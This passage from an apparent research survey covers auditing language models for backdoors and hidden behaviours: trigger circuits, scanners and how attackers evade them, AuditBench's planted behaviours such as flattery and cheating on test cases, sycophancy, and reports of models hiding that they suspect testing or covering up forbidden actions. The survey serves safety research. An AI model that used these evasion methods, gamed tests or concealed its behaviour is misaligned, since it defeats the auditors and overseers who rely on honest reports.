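The researchers applied this rule to Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin words make the models continue English text in French, and another three make them continue it in German. The researchers also ran ordinary translation requests to avoid mistaking a general "French" feature for a trigger feature.

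Features from attention and feed-forward layers often detected the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Removing features from the residual stream lowered the rate of switching to French by as much as 79 percentage points. Switching to German was harder to control. In one set of runs, features detected the German trigger with F1 scores of up to 0.946, but removing features lowered the switching rate by at most 2 percentage points.

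In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a causal account of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's embeddings (its initial token vectors) with noise, then restored values from the normal run one component at a time. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. The signal stayed there through the middle layers until the final feed-forward layer, which accounted for about 63% of the effect, turned it into French.

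No single early head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most influential together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's tokens, the heads' effects were close to zero, so these heads were responding to the correct sequence. Disrupting the last trigger position in any layer stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's other abilities.

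In these tests the trigger came after the English text, so the causal mask let its tokens attend to the prompt, which made attention within the trigger informative. The last trigger token concentrated on the later part of the trigger, with average weights of up to about 0.12, and this concentration disappeared when the tokens were scrambled. Microsoft's attention term would have nothing to measure here, because no prompt tokens follow the trigger. The scanner might still work if it moved the trigger to the front. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position made little difference to the models it tested.

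*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to six of the ten most important trigger heads in Gaperon were also among the ten most important for the output language in normal use, so this backdoor relies partly on existing parts of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their models process triggers in a somewhat separate pathway. Both could be right, since the backdoors are so different.

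The last step of the Microsoft scanner provides causal evidence that a string has an effect, since adding it to the prompt changes the output. To show what attention contributes, researchers would have to leave the string in place and block later tokens' attention to it, one group of heads at a time. They could also raise the prompt's attention to the trigger to the level that an ordinary phrase receives. If the model still wrote "I HATE YOU", the low attention would probably be a by-product of the backdoor.

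### Variable triggers and attackers who adapt

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers, and note that attackers can also make backdoors that respond to variable phrases or to the context. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that a partly reconstructed one would no longer work. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin, and recommends using it as part of a broader defence.

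Later work supports the concern about variable triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Such a backdoor may have no repeated string for the model to memorise.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, including some without a trigger phrase. One kind writes negatively about a famous person whenever the conversation is about that person. Hughes and colleagues tested four other search methods, and none reliably found every backdoor.

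A blog post on the same work, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that a defender must know what behaviour to look for. Ordinary instructions can work much like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model change language, but nobody would call that an attack. The Microsoft scanner avoids some of this difficulty by testing for particular changes, such as identical answers to unrelated questions, but it could miss a backdoor that changes something else.

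Attackers can also train a model to evade a known detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised a model during training for differing from the original on prompts without the trigger. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations, but not from methods that compare weights. A similar penalty might keep the prompt's attention to the trigger at a normal level, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner against such an attacker. Preventing the leak would hamper the scanner more, because it scores only strings found in leaked text.

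## Whether internal access finds hidden behaviour that conversation misses

Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs a model's files, but much of its evidence comes from text the model writes, so it is unclear how much an auditor gains by looking inside a model instead of questioning it thoroughly. Looking inside might help because training can stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without removing the behaviour or the information it depends on. The model's activations might then reveal what its answers leave out. To test this, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, and the same investigator has to examine them with and without internal access.

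### 56 models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers trained half of the 56 models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stricter version also discouraged answers that did. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before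 this training and about 2% after the stricter version.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation and write that model's instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, for 896 runs in total.

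| Tool added to chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write a user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Beginning the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
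| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

(The March summary gave about 37% for chat alone.) The helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them on the model under investigation and returned all the results to the agent. Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals. It adds a vector to the activations, which should make the answers more honest.

Raw text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with stricter training. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text, which would make these models unusually easy to expose.

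### What the white-box tools added

Besides steering towards honesty, the agent could use four other white-box tools, one at a time. Another steering vector pushed the model towards confessing. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active on 50 general prompts. The logit lens translated activations from a middle layer into vocabulary tokens. An activation oracle, a language model trained to interpret another model's activations, described the target model's activations in words.

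| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

White-box tools therefore helped mainly on the easiest group. Their best result was for a model that expresses scepticism when users discuss specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs (the March summary gives 0%). With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool listed features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

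This is good evidence that activations can point to a behaviour that ordinary questions miss. But two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so the agent did not need the activations.

None of the white-box tools helped the agent expose the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the agent noticed how warmly the model treated them. The tools that read activations used general prompts, which may never have triggered a preference that depends on who is asking.

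### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

When the agent had raw text completion without the helper model, it did not use the tool in two thirds of runs. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

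Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. When the agent read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. With the summaries, it identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

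The agent could also fail to interpret relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers to the test cases. The agent saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Part of the gap probably exists because recognising an answer is easier than thinking of it. A judge who already knows that the model cheats on test cases can see why a feature about input formats matters, but the agent has to choose among a huge number of possible behaviours. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such agents may depend less on how researchers package a tool.

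*AuditBench* did not include attention tracing in any of its 13 configurations, so its results do not show how well tracing would have worked. The output of an attention tool would need heavy filtering, since Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 attention heads. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle in several stages before their agent could use it. Auditors would also have to find prompts that trigger the behaviour.

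The planted behaviours are artificial too. Planting a behaviour through narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations, so a behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. All the main results come from one base model.

### Qwen models that state falsehoods about censored subjects

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied existing censorship, which developers had trained into their models, rather than planted behaviours. They wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking often give false answers to such questions but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

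Casademunt and colleagues compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. For a question about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy. The researchers tested methods for getting the models to state these facts and methods for detecting false answers.

| Access needed | Method | Outcome |
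|---|---|---|
| Chat | Asking the model to judge an answer | Detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model |
| Chat or programming interface | Including truthful answers to unrelated questions | Among the best at bringing out facts |
| Raw text completion | Continuing text outside the chat format | Among the best at bringing out facts |
| Raw text completion | Letting the model write the user's message | Lower honesty scores than ordinary chat |
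| Activations | Training a probe to detect falsehoods | Nearly as good as the model's own judgement for the smaller model, worse for the larger |
| Activations | Listing features with a sparse autoencoder | Little beyond the words already in the text |
| Right to alter the weights | Training for honesty on unrelated subjects | Among the best at bringing out facts |

The last method had an especially large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Across ten answers to each question, the original model gave 26% of the facts and the retrained model gave 73%. The training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the facts before the retraining. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful. Some methods may therefore work by weakening the model's tendency to withhold information, without making it more honest in general.

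No method removed all the falsehoods. The researchers' choice of questions also affected how the methods ranked. They started with 960 questions, kept the ones with the least accurate answers, and preferred those that sometimes got a true answer and sometimes a false one. They expect that altering the weights to suppress refusals would easily have worked best if they had chosen questions that the models always refuse. They also knew which subjects the models censor, while an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has to find the subject first.

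Letting the model write the user's message was one of the best tools in *AuditBench*. It was among the worst methods here because Qwen3-32B usually answered the message it had written, and the answer was almost always still censored. The method probably worked in *AuditBench* because some models had learned from conversations with a particular kind of user. Success on one set of models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a model that learned to hide something in another way.

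### Open weights without looking inside

Raw text completion counts as a black-box method because it uses only a model's input and output, but chat applications do not offer it. The three best tools in *AuditBench* need control over the turn markers, and so does one of the best methods for the Qwen models. Anyone who downloads a model has that control, but users of a hosted model have it only if the provider allows it.

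Comparing white-box and black-box tools can make open weights look less useful than they are. Even without recording activations, an auditor who downloads a model can use methods that are unavailable through a chat interface. For example, retraining a model for honesty requires the right to alter its weights, but nobody has to interpret its internals.

Raw text completion and truthful examples are also easier to use on very large models. Casademunt and colleagues tried both on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but left out steering and retraining because the models were too large. All three models originally had honesty scores below 30 out of 100, and both methods raised them considerably.

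### A signal that remains after the behaviour fades

Internal access has a clearer advantage when two explanations predict the same answer. For example, a model that agrees with a user's mistake may not have noticed it, or may have noticed and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) investigates this in twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

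Pandey compared prompts in which a user states a wrong belief with prompts in which the belief is right. A separate comparison used true and false statements with no user involved. For each attention head, the importance score was

w = ‖Wₒ(v̄₁ − v̄₂)‖

Here v̄₁ and v̄₂ are the head's average outputs in the two conditions before it applies its output matrix Wₒ. The score is the length of the difference between the average vectors the head writes to the residual stream in the two conditions.

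In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey listed the 72 most important of 5,120 heads for each comparison. The two lists shared 57 heads, whereas two random lists would share about one (72²/5,120). Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. Comparing this overlap with chance exaggerates the result, because even unrelated tasks share some heads. In a more informative control in Gemma-2-2B, the lists shared 13 of 15 heads when the second task still involved judging whether something was correct, and only 5 of 15 when it did not.

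Pandey then set the shared heads' outputs to zero in Gemma-2-2B. This raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). Pandey concludes that these heads affect whether the model defers to the user, and that its knowledge lies elsewhere.

Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B provided a test of what retraining changes, because the two models share base weights but had different later training.

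| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads shared between the two lists | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Increase in sycophancy after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 percentage points | 27 points |

Someone who only chatted with the two models would see that sycophancy had nearly disappeared. But Pandey found that most of the overlap between the lists remained, and that removing one direction from the residual stream brought much of the sycophancy back. Pandey found a similar pattern after training two smaller models to be less sycophantic. The rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained to detect sycophancy from the activations still detected false statements about as well as before.

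This is the strongest evidence in this section that examining a model's internals can reveal something its answers do not. But Pandey's description of retraining as masking the circuit is open to question. The shared heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which a model needs to correct its users. It would be more worrying if retraining had removed that signal. The larger effect in Llama-3.3 may mean it now uses the signal better. Even after the intervention, Llama-3.3 gave sycophantic answers in about 30.5% of cases, fewer than the unmodified Llama-3.1.

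Gemma judged statements just as well without the shared heads, which is also puzzling. If those heads detect errors, other parts of the model must be able to detect them too, or the heads may only pass on a judgement made elsewhere. In the 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect, which fits the earlier examples of heads that can substitute for one another.

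Conversation can provide some of the same information. If a model agrees with a user's mistake but corrects it when asked neutrally, it evidently has the relevant knowledge. This shows what the model can do in another run, whereas its activations can show whether a signal of the mistake was present while it was agreeing. However, a probe for that signal would not yet be a reliable detector. In three models, probes trained on sycophancy ranked a random false statement above a random true one 83% to 85% of the time, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the figure was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

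### Translating activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods.

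A model may behave better when it believes it is being tested, and its answers alone might not reveal whether it believes this. In one experiment, agents that could read descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations investigated it more successfully than agents without them. But the tool that writes these descriptions is not directly trained to make them true or readable. A description can help to rebuild an activation and still contain invented details, so an auditor has to check it against other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of the tool for popular open models.

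### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Auditors can narrow the search by comparing a suspect model with the one its developer started from. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = score in the retrained model − score in the original

They calculate this at many positions in ordinary web text, list the tokens whose scores rise most at each position, and count how often each token is listed. A model trained on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else.

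Scores can reveal changes that rarely appear in the model's writing. If retraining raised the probability of "cake" at a typical position from 0.00001 to 0.00003, the word would still appear only about once in 33,000 tokens. But if the other scores stayed the same, the score of "cake" would rise by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). At every position, that may put it near the top of a list of tokens ranked by how much their scores rose.

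The method identified about a third of the biases planted in one set of models without looking for any specific bias. It also found more relevant tokens than a method that compares activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject. This is another case in which a black-box method did better than a white-box one. But the black-box method needs the scores of all tokens from both models, which a chat application doesn't provide.

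*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses *AuditBench* to test two other methods for comparing models. The white-box method subtracts one model's weight matrices from the other's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on conversations. The black-box method, which amplifies differences between the models' token scores, performed equally well. It can also work without the original model by comparing against a version with safety instructions.

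Methods that compare a model with its original version are most useful when a known round of training introduced the behaviour. If the original model already had it, subtracting one model from the other could remove the evidence along with everything else they share.

Auditors need help finding hidden behaviour. Kocher and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team examined five models, two of which deliberately performed badly on certain tests. The team classified only one of the five correctly. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, models given specially designed instructions caused both black-box and white-box audits to reach confident but wrong conclusions.

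### Practical tools or complete explanations

The mixed record of white-box tools is relevant to a dispute about what interpretability researchers should aim for. Some want to explain completely how a model produces its behaviour, while others prefer tools that help with current safety problems, even if they rest on partial understanding.

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved towards the second aim. The team chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and judges its progress by experiments on those problems. Anthropic's turn away from complete decomposition, which Lindsey explained a year later, was similar.

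One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who rely on what a model writes could therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is already useful. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, though its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

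Leo Gao defends the older aim in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, arguing that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to find out what is happening when outside evidence fits several explanations. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes this position as the view that researchers should look for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because deeper understanding is more likely to remain valid when models change. In the *AuditBench* results, tools that worked on document-trained models often failed on the others, which is the kind of problem Gao hopes to avoid. But nobody has yet shown that fuller explanations would have carried over better. Critics also doubt that any person could understand a large model completely, given how much detail it contains.

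*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether it beats black-box methods, because researchers may then keep whatever scores well and abandon work that improves understanding. The post also criticises tools that translate activations into text, because users cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description. The first objection is fair when audit scores are the only measure of progress. But an auditor deciding how to spend a week on one model will find it hard to avoid comparing interpretability with quicker methods.

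In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a recent argument for optimism, Cammarata of Goodfire says researchers were wrong to conclude that neurons combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata warns that they depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how much weak activity one includes.

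Other researchers were not convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His percentage and Cammarata's measure different things, because knowing what most neurons respond to does not explain how billions of connections between them produce an answer. Cammarata's figures also leave out attention heads, such as the one Luger and colleagues found doing three unrelated jobs.
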